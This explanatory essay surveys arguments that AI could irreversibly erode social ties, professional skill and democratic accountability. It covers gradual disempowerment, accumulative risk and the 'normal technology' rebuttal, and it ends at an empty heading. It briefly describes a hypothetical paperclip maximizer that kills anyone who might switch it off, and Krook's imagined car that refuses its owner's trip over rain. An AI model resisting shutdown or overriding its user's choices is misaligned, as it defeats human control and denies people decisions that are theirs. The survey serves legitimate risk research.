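# Could AI do irreversible damage to social life, professional judgment and democratic government?

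## What is said to be at risk, and what "irreversible" means

Some scholars argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could do lasting damage to the ties between people, to the independent judgment of professionals such as doctors, and to democratic government. They are concerned about AI roughly like what people already use, such as chatbots that answer questions and keep people company, programs that read medical scans, and software that helps officials decide who gets benefits. They expect the damage to come from these systems spreading to more people and more tasks, and think some of it may be impossible to undo.

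This differs from the better-known fear that a very capable machine will escape control and seize power, because it does not require a machine with aims of its own. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the gradual loss of human influence as a separate route to catastrophe that need not begin with a disaster. People and institutions hand over decisions because software seems faster or more reliable. Each handover may be sensible, but together they can weaken the institutions people use to dispute a decision or change the arrangement. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors, go further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and argue that AI wears down courts, universities and the press even when people use it as its makers intended.

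The argument is about spread, so the number of users matters. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put its total at 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). That is about one person in seven worldwide, if every user is a different person. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's chatbot app, Gemini, had passed 1 billion monthly users by late October, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures can't be added together, because many people use both products and one count is weekly and the other monthly. They also don't show how much people rely on chatbots, since someone who asked for a recipe counts the same as someone who confides in a chatbot every night. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave no figure for daily use.

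Rijo's article also reports that Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute through the interface companies use to build them into their own software, over four times the level of a year before. This number may matter more, because a person who tires of a chatbot can delete it but cannot delete a model that runs inside the software of a bank or a hospital. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI's spread through most industries to that of electricity and the internet, and adds that the social harms are diffuse, which makes them hard to study or forecast.

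### Ties, professional judgment and answerable government

Suppose a man who used to ring his sister after a bad day at work now tells a chatbot instead. It replies at once, usually takes his side and asks for nothing back. One such evening does no harm, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* raises the concern that constant companionship of this sort could make effortless support feel normal and real relationships seem less rewarding. So far this is more a hypothesis than a finding. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) lists displaced relationships as a possible effect, but also notes limited evidence on social cohesion and a lack of research on long-term effects.

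Professional autonomy is the freedom of trained practitioners to use their own judgment within the standards of their profession. Doctors are the main example. Suppose software rates a patient's chest pain as low risk, but the doctor thinks the patient looks ill and orders another test. The doctor needs the skill to notice what the rating leaves out and the hospital's permission to act on it, and can lose either one while keeping the other. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that habitually consulting chatbots contributes to deskilling (the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task) and also changes what people expect of experts. A patient who has already read a chatbot's fluent answer may mistake a doctor's honest hesitation for incompetence.

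Government answers to citizens when they can find out who made a decision, get reasons for it, and vote out the people responsible if the reasons are bad. A woman whose housing benefit stops can ordinarily appeal to an official, then to a tribunal, and she can vote at the next election. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) imagines a welfare system in which several AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, pass assessments of applicants to one another. A doubtful signal about one applicant spreads, the agents converge on a shared assessment, and help goes to other people. The result works like a social score, although nobody designed one, and no official can explain it or answer for it. This is a thought experiment, and the paper states explicitly that such systems may never appear. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) raises the same problem on a larger scale, suggesting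 that groups might deliberately delegate a policy such as taxation to AI, or might drift into depending on AI for essential functions.

Those who think AI could irreversibly damage social life, professional judgment and democratic government believe that each supports the others. Hartzog and Silbey start from the sociology of institutions. In their account, a hospital or a court works because the people inside it learn from one another, hold defined roles, and argue before they decide. They say AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people, and so damages all of this at once.

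Professional skill depends partly on social ties, since a junior doctor learns by working beside a senior one. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, a review of Hartzog and Silbey's article states that offloading work to machines disrupts this slow transfer of know-how. Accountability in turn depends on this skill, because a court or a health minister cannot check a diagnostic program without doctors who can tell when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly cites researchers who think that weaker decision-making skills could impair human oversight of AI in critical sectors. Social ties are also said to support democracy directly. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *what will humans become if they lose the agora* points to the public square of ancient Greece, where citizens discussed a common set of facts face to face, and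 asks how democracy could survive if each person lived in a private world.

A society that lost control of its government would also lose its means of repairing damage to social life and professional judgment. Government licenses doctors, can protect their right to overrule a machine, and can set rules for chatbots. Health professionals were drawing this connection as early as May 2023. In a release from the medical publisher BMJ Group (2023), they called on colleagues to sound the alarm about AI and said it could benefit humanity only if people protected democracy and kept power in check.

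These links are plausible, but most of the support is theoretical. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 published frameworks, and one of its categories includes over-reliance on AI that compromises autonomy and weakens social ties. This shows that the worry is common among people who write about AI risk, but it is not evidence that they are right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the wider social effects of eroded autonomy among the gaps in the evidence. Few studies have followed the same chatbot users for long.

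### Four senses of "irreversible"

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers on threats to whole societies and makes "irreversible change" one of its 13 categories of risk. The category covers profound, negative, long-term changes to social structures, norms and relationships that "may be difficult or impossible to reverse". The paper describes the literature and does not judge how plausible any of the risks are. Because the definition includes both "difficult" and "impossible", evidence that a change would be hard to reverse can easily be mistaken for evidence that it would be permanent.

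A loss is irreversible in the strict sense if no effort or expense could undo it. It is irreversible in the practical sense if people could undo it in principle, but nobody is likely to accept the effort, expense or time required.

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads chest scans well, and stops teaching new doctors to read scans without it. Twenty years later, every doctor who could do so has retired. The hospital could still rebuild the skill using archived scans, surviving textbooks and teachers hired from elsewhere. But it would have to pay for years of training, work more slowly in the meantime, and explain to patients why trainees were making mistakes that the software avoids. If no manager will ever agree to that, the loss is irreversible in practice.

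The loss is still far from strictly irreversible. Even if every doctor had lost the skill, people could work it out again by comparing scans with what surgeons and pathologists find in the body. But nobody could recover the unwritten knowledge of a particular doctor who died before passing it on. Strict losses like that do happen, but they tend to be narrow. Claims that AI will irreversibly damage medicine or democracy are nearly always about practical irreversibility, so they are partly forecasts of what people will be willing to pay to undo the damage. Such forecasts can be wrong, because a scandal or a week-long outage could make a hospital spend money it had refused to spend for years.

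Harm can also be final for the person who suffers it even if the institution recovers. Suppose a hospital's software repeatedly misses one type of tumor, no doctor on the ward is able to notice, and a patient dies. The hospital then brings back its old training, and within ten years its doctors are as good as before. A historian of the hospital would record a temporary lapse, even though a patient died because of it. Averages taken over decades can hide much of this harm, including that done to a family that lost its home while a benefits office was fixing its software.

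The remaining case is a change that nobody wants to reverse. The hospital could restart its training cheaply, but the doctors find unaided reading tedious and the patients trust the software more, so it never does, and nobody regrets it. This may not be a loss, since few people regret that the slide rule fell out of use. But the change may itself have produced the preference. Companion chatbots (chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant) raise this worry because someone used to effortless support may sincerely find friends tiring. Asking people whether they are content won't settle the matter, because they would say yes in either case. People who know both ways of living or working, such as doctors who read scans for years before the software came, are better placed to judge.

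In any of these cases, a loss can last a long time without being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about the collapse of whole civilizations, separate how severe a loss is from how long it lasts and whether recovery remains possible. A failure to recover by some date, they argue, does not establish permanence. Twenty years without unaided readers shows only that the hospital has not yet rebuilt the skill. Anyone who calls the loss permanent must explain why the hospital would remain unable or unwilling to rebuild it. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same test to people who hand decisions to machines, who have permanently lost their influence only when no realistic means of restoring it remains. The word "realistic" brings their standard close to practical irreversibility.

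### Persistence and removability

Studies of AI seldom measure irreversibility directly. They measure parts of it: whether an effect occurs, whether it remains after the AI is removed (persistence), and whether the people affected, or their institutions, are able and willing to remove the AI (removability). A loss lasts if the effect occurs, and either it would remain without the AI or people cannot or will not remove the AI.

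Suppose researchers test some older doctors at the hospital, who learned to read scans before the software arrived and have since grown rusty. After three months without the software, they read scans as well as they ever did. This is very reassuring evidence that the loss of skill does not persist once the software is removed. But the hospital now treats twice as many patients as it used to, because the software is fast. Its insurer pays only for scans that the software has checked, and the maker of the scanners no longer sells a model without it. As a result, nobody can give the doctors three months without the software. If no one can ever switch it off, their skill is lost for good, even though they could fully recover it without the software.

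The reverse can happen too. Another hospital might be able to cancel its contract with a month's notice, but have young doctors who never learned to read a scan. It could easily remove the software, but those doctors still couldn't read scans until someone taught them.

Persistence and removability also affect each other. The longer doctors go without practice, the more dangerous it becomes to switch the software off, so a hospital that could easily have removed it in the first year may not dare to in the tenth. Removal also depends on people's willingness. Almost anyone can delete a companion chatbot, but a person who has come to prefer it to other company may never do so.

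This limits what a single study can establish. An experiment that takes AI away from volunteers and tests them a week later can provide evidence about whether its effects persist, but not about whether AI could be removed outside the experiment, because the experimenters removed it themselves. A study of a hospital's contracts, staffing and patient numbers might show that the hospital cannot do without its software, but not whether the doctors would recover if the software were removed.

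There are three broad positions on these questions. The first is that small losses can build up until a society can no longer reverse them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this view under the name "accumulative risk", and Jan Kulveit and co-authors develop it under the name "gradual disempowerment". Some people connect it to the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. The second position is that societies adapt to new technology, notice what they are losing, and change course while they still can. The third is that holding AI back also does lasting harm, for instance when a patient dies of a disease that the software would have caught.

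## The view that gradual losses could become permanent

People who study threats to humanity usually picture one terrible event. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It seizes the world's resources and kills anyone who might switch it off, because both lead to more paperclips. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis and proposes a second hypothesis alongside it.

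Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI also leads to extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover, but through a series of smaller disruptions, none of which threatens civilization by itself. Together they weaken a society's resilience (its capacity to absorb a shock and recover) until an event that it would once have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission looks minor but the total changes the climate. She allows for partial recoveries along the way, as long as the overall trend is toward fragility.

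The reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. When one power station fails, for example, nearby stations take on its load, and some of them may overload and fail too. A small trading error can similarly set off a chain of automated trades. How far a failure spreads depends less on its initial size than on how close the other parts already were to their limits. Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to the economy, politics and the military, and to the connections between them.

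### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

The scenario begins with AI assistants that run homes and offices and keep people company. Some of these assistants give each user propaganda that fits the user's prejudices and adjust it as the user responds. Each success makes the next one easier. Convincing fakes become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.

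Meanwhile, criminals break into household devices such as refrigerators and link them into networks that attack power grids and telephone systems. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. People also lose their usual ways of checking what is true, because forged documents look real and a message that seems to be from a friend may be from someone else.

In this scenario, governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. By 2040 people censor themselves in case someone is watching. The surveillance has some precedent. Kasirzadeh cites phone hacking against opposition politicians in Greece and spyware used against civil society groups in Poland.

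In one scenario, the economy changes faster than workers can retrain. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. A basic income might have helped, but companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc, and automated trading makes markets more volatile. People have less privacy and free expression, and officials use AI to single out some groups for scrutiny.

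Each of these problems makes the others harder to fix. Kasirzadeh explains some of the links and leaves others implicit. For instance, concentrated wealth blocks the taxes that would ease unemployment, and people who fear surveillance are reluctant to protest about either problem. Anyone who does speak out has to compete with large amounts of fake content.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. Riots follow, and efforts to restore order falter because people no longer trust officials or the news. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, which used to make small errors, now make serious ones. Every government is too busy with problems at home to help coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society may never recover from a blackout that working institutions might have limited to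 a very bad month.

The scenario requires AI more capable than today's, though not superintelligent. Deepfakes and spyware already exist, but AI systems cannot yet maintain themselves so well that 40% of jobs disappear without replacement.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse would spread, but it would be permanent only if the survivors could not rebuild, perhaps because no undamaged region was left to help them. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this is a reason to build monitoring systems, though she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and what the warning signs would be.

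Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made part of this case before ChatGPT existed, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. A risk factor, in their sense, makes some other catastrophe more likely or makes people worse at responding to it, even if it destroys nothing itself. A war between great powers would also be a risk factor. They mostly discuss AI that ranks social media posts and recognizes faces. They argue that ranking posts for engagement polarizes voters, polarized voters elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and a deadlocked legislature handles a pandemic or climate change badly. Their main example is false claims about vaccines during COVID-19. They say they leave out a full account of AI's benefits, so they identify ways AI could weaken a society's responses without estimating its net effect.

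### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could gradually and permanently lose their influence over how society runs, without any sudden shock. Society would keep functioning in the meantime, and the economy might boom. Nobody has to plan this, unlike an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize the state. The argument is roughly as follows, with a note on the kind of AI each premise requires.

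1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's labor, taxes, consent and attention. (This is a claim about history and the present, and requires no AI.)
2. AI can supply much of what people used to supply, so the need for people shrinks. (Existing AI does some of this. The full claim requires systems that can do most human work better or more cheaply.)
3. Competition punishes firms, states and individuals that hold back. (Existing AI already creates some of this pressure, and more capable AI would create more.)
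4. As institutions need people less, people lose the power to make institutions serve them. (On a large scale, this requires more capable AI.)
5. Losses in one domain weaken the defenses in the others. (This can happen with existing AI, or with none, but the worst cases require more capable AI.)
6. People therefore lose the means of undoing the change, and the loss becomes effectively irreversible. (This requires more capable AI.)

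On this view, people control institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also without trying, because institutions cannot run without them. For example, a woman can buy coffee because many strangers want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. Labor has received about 60% of national income in the United States for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended control matters more than people realize and is hard to notice "because we have never seen its absence".

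States have also needed people. Rulers who wanted taxes, soldiers and educated workers had reasons to offer schools and political rights in return. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income. Rentier governments depend less on their citizens' taxes, and their citizens take less part in politics. Culture has had a similar but weaker safeguard, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems can spread among themselves could survive without human followers.

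Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to the rest. The fear is that AI will be able to do the rest as well. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. If the real economy behaved like this, workers would see no warning in their pay until late. Skills could also decline before any machine can replace them, because students may avoid training for work that they expect AI to take over, and firms may stop paying for that training. This requires only an expectation about AI, so it could happen now.

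On this view, people would go along with these losses because of competition and social pressure. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps human administrators may fall behind one that automates their work. If most conversation and entertainment runs through AI, a person who avoids it will miss much of what everyone else is doing. Kulveit and colleagues see early signs of these pressures in AI companies that resist regulation, states that race one another, and people who want to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with chatbots.

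The most original part of the argument is its explanation of why a healthy institution's attempt to rescue a failing one, as when a government regulates a market, could backfire. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI companies. This prevents poverty, but people now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI by controlling what circulates, it gains more power over what its own voters hear. Giving voters more power over the state would help with that, but would leave the state more exposed to any influence AI has had on their opinions. Each remedy moves the burden onto another institution that is itself under strain. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both this account and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes things worse, but Kulveit and colleagues do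 at least give a reason for expecting it. Influence can pass from one institution to another whether or not it serves people, as when tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

In the milder version of this outcome, life could be comfortable, with low crime, working public services and continued elections, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

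In both versions, recovery is hard because people lose the means to force companies and governments to change course, even if they remember how to run a factory or a ministry. A strike does not hurt a company without workers, a tax revolt does not hurt a state that lives on other income, and a government with good enough surveillance can stop a protest before it starts. Kulveit and colleagues do not say where the point of no return lies, though other researchers have approached that question with mathematical models of dependence. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so. They expect legal limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them.

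### What institutions live on

Hartzog and Silbey, whose three charges against AI concern expertise, decision-making and human connection, rely much less on future technology.

Hartzog and Silbey distinguish an institution from an organization. A hospital is an organization, while medicine is an institution, a set of shared norms about how to treat patients and whom to trust. Institutions last because they adapt. Hartzog and Silbey worry that an institution could lose the ability to adapt, which it would also need in order to recover.

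They argue that AI damages expertise whether it is right or wrong. When it is right, staff get less practice and managers see less reason to employ them. When it is wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistake, or the people the institution serves suffer.

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that when AI makes decisions, the rules it applies are hidden in software. If an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn that a bill has gone up but not why, and so has nothing to dispute. The insurer's staff can't reconsider the rule either if they don't know what it is. Hartzog and Silbey add that institutions sometimes depend on a person who disobeys. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided not to report a warning of incoming American missiles, and the warning turned out to be false. They argue that an AI system has nothing at stake and no reason to defy anyone.

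Hartzog and Silbey think human connection matters because colleagues have to put up with one another. People learn to handle disagreement by disagreeing, and a flattering chatbot gives them little practice. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates extra work or makes no sense. 54% of the workers saw the colleague who sent it as less creative, and 42% saw the colleague as less trustworthy. This is evidence that careless use of AI damages working relationships, but not that the damage lasts. According to the Jotwell review, their article extends the argument to civic life, where isolation weakens the habit of doing things for others in the expectation that they will do the same.

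Hartzog and Silbey concede that many institutions were slow and fragile before AI. They discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson for using AI safely in public administration, with clear human accountability, staff who can verify that the system works, and no AI where it would damage legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that these safeguards would survive in offices under pressure to save money or finish quickly, so their pessimism is as much about human incentives as about software. Their warning that "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution" applies only to a society without rules to contain AI.

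### Handing over decisions to a machine that means well

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, asks what would happen if AI worked perfectly. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. By AGI he means AI that can do a wide range of human tasks independently.

His argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that people have autonomy and nothing could compensate them for losing it. The second is that AI will become smarter than people at many tasks. The third is that people will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves only leads to worse results. The fourth is that once machines make the important decisions, institutions will come to prefer machine decisions and resist human ones. He concludes that people would then have to choose between freedom and a better life.

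Krook's most concrete example is self-driving cars. He cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92% fewer for injuries. Figures like these make it reasonable to ask whether people should drive at all. Krook imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because it is raining and the roads are dangerous. The car may be right about the roads, but the owner no longer decides whether the party is worth the risk.

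Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years in one, under her father, while she continued to tour and perform. Krook concludes that humanity might also need a long time to regain its independence. Spears plainly kept many of her abilities throughout but lacked the power to end the arrangement. She could ask a judge to end it, but it is not clear whom humanity could ask if it were in her position.

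Krook also expects people to lose their abilities, in what he calls a "slow and irrevocable decline". His evidence for this is more modest and comes from existing AI. He cites a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals, in which those who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. The survey relied on their own reports and did not test whether they could still do their work without AI. He also notes that people already ask chatbots for legal and medical advice, and that dating apps are experimenting with choosing matches for their users. These uses of AI make it more plausible that people would hand over larger decisions, but don't show that they would be unable to take them back.

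### What would have to be true

The four accounts of permanent loss differ in their details, but between them they depend on the following empirical claims.

1. AI already weakens social ties, professional judgment or answerable government, beyond the decline that other causes would have produced anyway.
2. The damage persists after people stop using the AI, or else people cannot or will not stop.
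3. Damage in one domain spreads to others faster than healthy institutions can repair it.
4. Hospitals, firms and governments that hold back lose so much by it that most of them give in, and laws to protect them either don't pass or don't work.
5. People notice the danger too late, or notice in time but fail to act together.
6. At some point, the loss becomes irreversible, at least in practice. For Kasirzadeh, this means that a weakened society could not rebuild after a shock.
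7. AI becomes able to do most of the work and make most of the decisions that people now do and make. Kulveit and colleagues and Krook need this claim, but Hartzog and Silbey could be right about courts and universities without it.
8. Institutions have served people largely because they needed them, and law, habit and conscience would not be enough to replace that need. This claim matters most to Kulveit and colleagues.

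## The view that societies adapt and reverse course

Most people who hold this view accept that AI does harm, but they expect doctors, voters and governments to notice and change course, as they eventually did with unsafe cars. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies while people stayed in control of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

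Their list of likely harms includes eroded social trust, a declining free press and democratic backsliding. They call these extremely serious but doubt that such harms threaten humanity's survival. Kasirzadeh attributes the harms partly to attackers such as hackers, while they worry about ordinary companies and officials who use AI to pursue their own interests.

### Why change might come slowly enough

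Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a decision by one person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to laws, habits and workplaces. In their view, most of AI's benefits and harms come from its use, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not change society quickly.

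Their main example is electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

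Safety concerns also slow the spread of AI. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why people are slow to adopt complex models where mistakes can do serious harm. But the tool reached hospitals with the fault in it, so caution was not enough in this case.

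They also give an example of how much user numbers can overstate reliance on AI. In August 2024, well before today's models, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Slow diffusion would give people time to notice a loss while they could still reverse it, but it protects some things better than others. A hospital has to buy software, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a lonely person can start confiding in a chatbot right away. The factory example is also less reassuring than it seems, because adapting to a technology can cause lock-in, where early choices make the alternatives too costly to return to. Once an owner had rebuilt a factory around electric power, going back to steam would have meant rebuilding it again.

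### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licenses or banning models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. They also think that relying on a few approved models would be dangerous, because one flaw could affect everything built on them. Similarly, malicious programs called worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows.

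Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen society's resilience through support for the free press, early warning systems, mandatory reporting of AI failures, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, among other measures. Most of these would be useful even if the two are wrong about AI. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast.

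A slow loss of friendship or professional judgment is harder to notice than a market crash. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point when they compare cars with social media. When a faulty car hurts someone, investigators can usually trace the injury to the car, and the maker's reputation suffers. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. The losses that worry Hartzog and Silbey look much more like the harms of social media, so resilience would depend on someone measuring them before they became obvious.

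### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

AI models improved quickly in the year after the essay appeared, but its authors kept their central claim. In his July keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the slowest stage is adaptation, when people reorganize work around the technology. He expects it to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even among software engineers, who took up AI early.

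Part of his evidence is that, over roughly two years, the accuracy of leading models on his team's tests rose dramatically while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an AI agent completes the same 70% of its tasks every time, a company can safely give it those tasks. But if it completes 70% on average and could fail at any of them, someone has to check everything it does.

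They did change their position on a sudden takeoff in AI's abilities, an idea they rejected in 2025 and saw no need to plan for. Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems starting to build much better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, though he doubts it would put everyone out of work at once. The abstract of his May talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) likewise calls the automation of most cognitive labor "worth taking seriously". This partly answers an objection raised in *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, that gradual effects at first do not show that AI will go on resembling earlier technologies.

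In a second essay with the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they concede that slow diffusion does not protect against every harm, because an attacker can do damage without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. They no longer expect a smooth transition "by default", and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. Their concession is about deliberate misuse, but a lonely person who turns to a chatbot does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI either.

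The largest shift in emphasis concerns institutions. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that adapting to advanced AI would take "dramatic institutional change". They still see institutions as a source of stability, but say institutions need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. They call resilience the most neglected part of the defense against AI risks.

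The May essay helps explain the neglect of resilience, which requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the American federal government has become bad at providing all three. That is a problem for their position, because they rely on capable government to repair the damage, and AI might weaken government.

### How people push back

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives a different reason to expect societies to change course. He objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides toward catastrophe with almost no opposition. He says their scenarios lack feedback that works like a thermostat, which switches off the heating when a room gets too warm. He describes several ways people might provide that feedback.

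One way societies change course is by reinterpreting a technology. People respond to what they believe it does, even when they are wrong. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, voters who blame AI for layoffs may demand limits on it even if bad management was the real cause. Opinion about a technology can also reverse. *Cyberdelics in context* describes how people came to associate digital technology with addiction and manipulation after years of seeing it as a means of personal liberation. Smartphones and social media spread during the same period, so a change of mind does not always lead to a change in behavior.

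People also organize against technology that threatens their work. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Neither revolt had much lasting direct effect. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals AI now threatens may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were.

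Psychologists use the term reactance for people's urge to regain a freedom they feel they are losing. The owner of Krook's self-driving car, which refuses to drive to a party, might well be furious, buy a different car, or vote for someone who promises to ban such refusals. But reactance depends on people noticing the restriction. A companion chatbot that agrees with everything may never provoke it, and Jedlička accepts that some people will come to prefer the company of AI.

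Finally, Jedlička suggests that political conflict could force governments to restrict AI. He imagines a bloc of AI companies, their employees and others who live off the industry, opposed by people who have lost jobs or independence to AI. He also expects the outcome to vary from place to place, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. That variation could make damage easier to reverse, since a country that kept doctors who work without AI, for example, could help retrain another country's.

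Jedlička does not promise a good outcome. Conflict can be violent, and he notes that the printing press helped spread Reformation ideas and plausibly contributed to the religious wars that followed. If a government suppresses a revolt against AI, the existing order may come out stronger, which could delay change for decades or settle a society's path permanently.

Jedlička also accepts that lock-in happens. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway track by law in 1846, and the choice shaped its railways from then on. Fossil fuels were deeply entrenched before people understood their effect on the climate. He warns against survivorship bias too, since societies have often escaped technological traps but may not escape the next one. His critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

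### Earlier alarms about new media

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Many parents today would be glad to see their children listen to a radio play instead of using their phones. Orben (2020) uses Preston's study in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* to show how alarms about new media repeat themselves.

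Orben's cycle has four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have little theory from the last technology to build on. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to that. In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Legislators restricted comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games. According to Orben, the evidence did not calm people's fears about any of these technologies.

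*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies this kind of argument to AI. Portable cameras, drones and wearable devices caused alarm about privacy before most people accepted them, and some of the current concern about AI may fade in the same way.

This history is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence of harm, but the end of the alarm isn't evidence that the harm is over, either. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. If so, worry will tend to fade as a technology becomes familiar, whether or not it did any damage. People got used to portable cameras, for example, but they may not have recovered whatever privacy they lost.

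It is also unclear how much damage radio and comics did, so they are weak evidence about recovery. Cars are a better test because they did real harm. In the early decades, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, and today's standards took about a century to develop. So societies can correct a serious harm, but doing so may take several generations and does not help people who have already been hurt.

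Orben herself doubts that correction will come in time. She cites David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are clear, control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". In a later report in *Science*, as described by the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague say research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account. If so, the problem is likely to be worse for AI, which changes faster than social media.

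### Whether people could still push back

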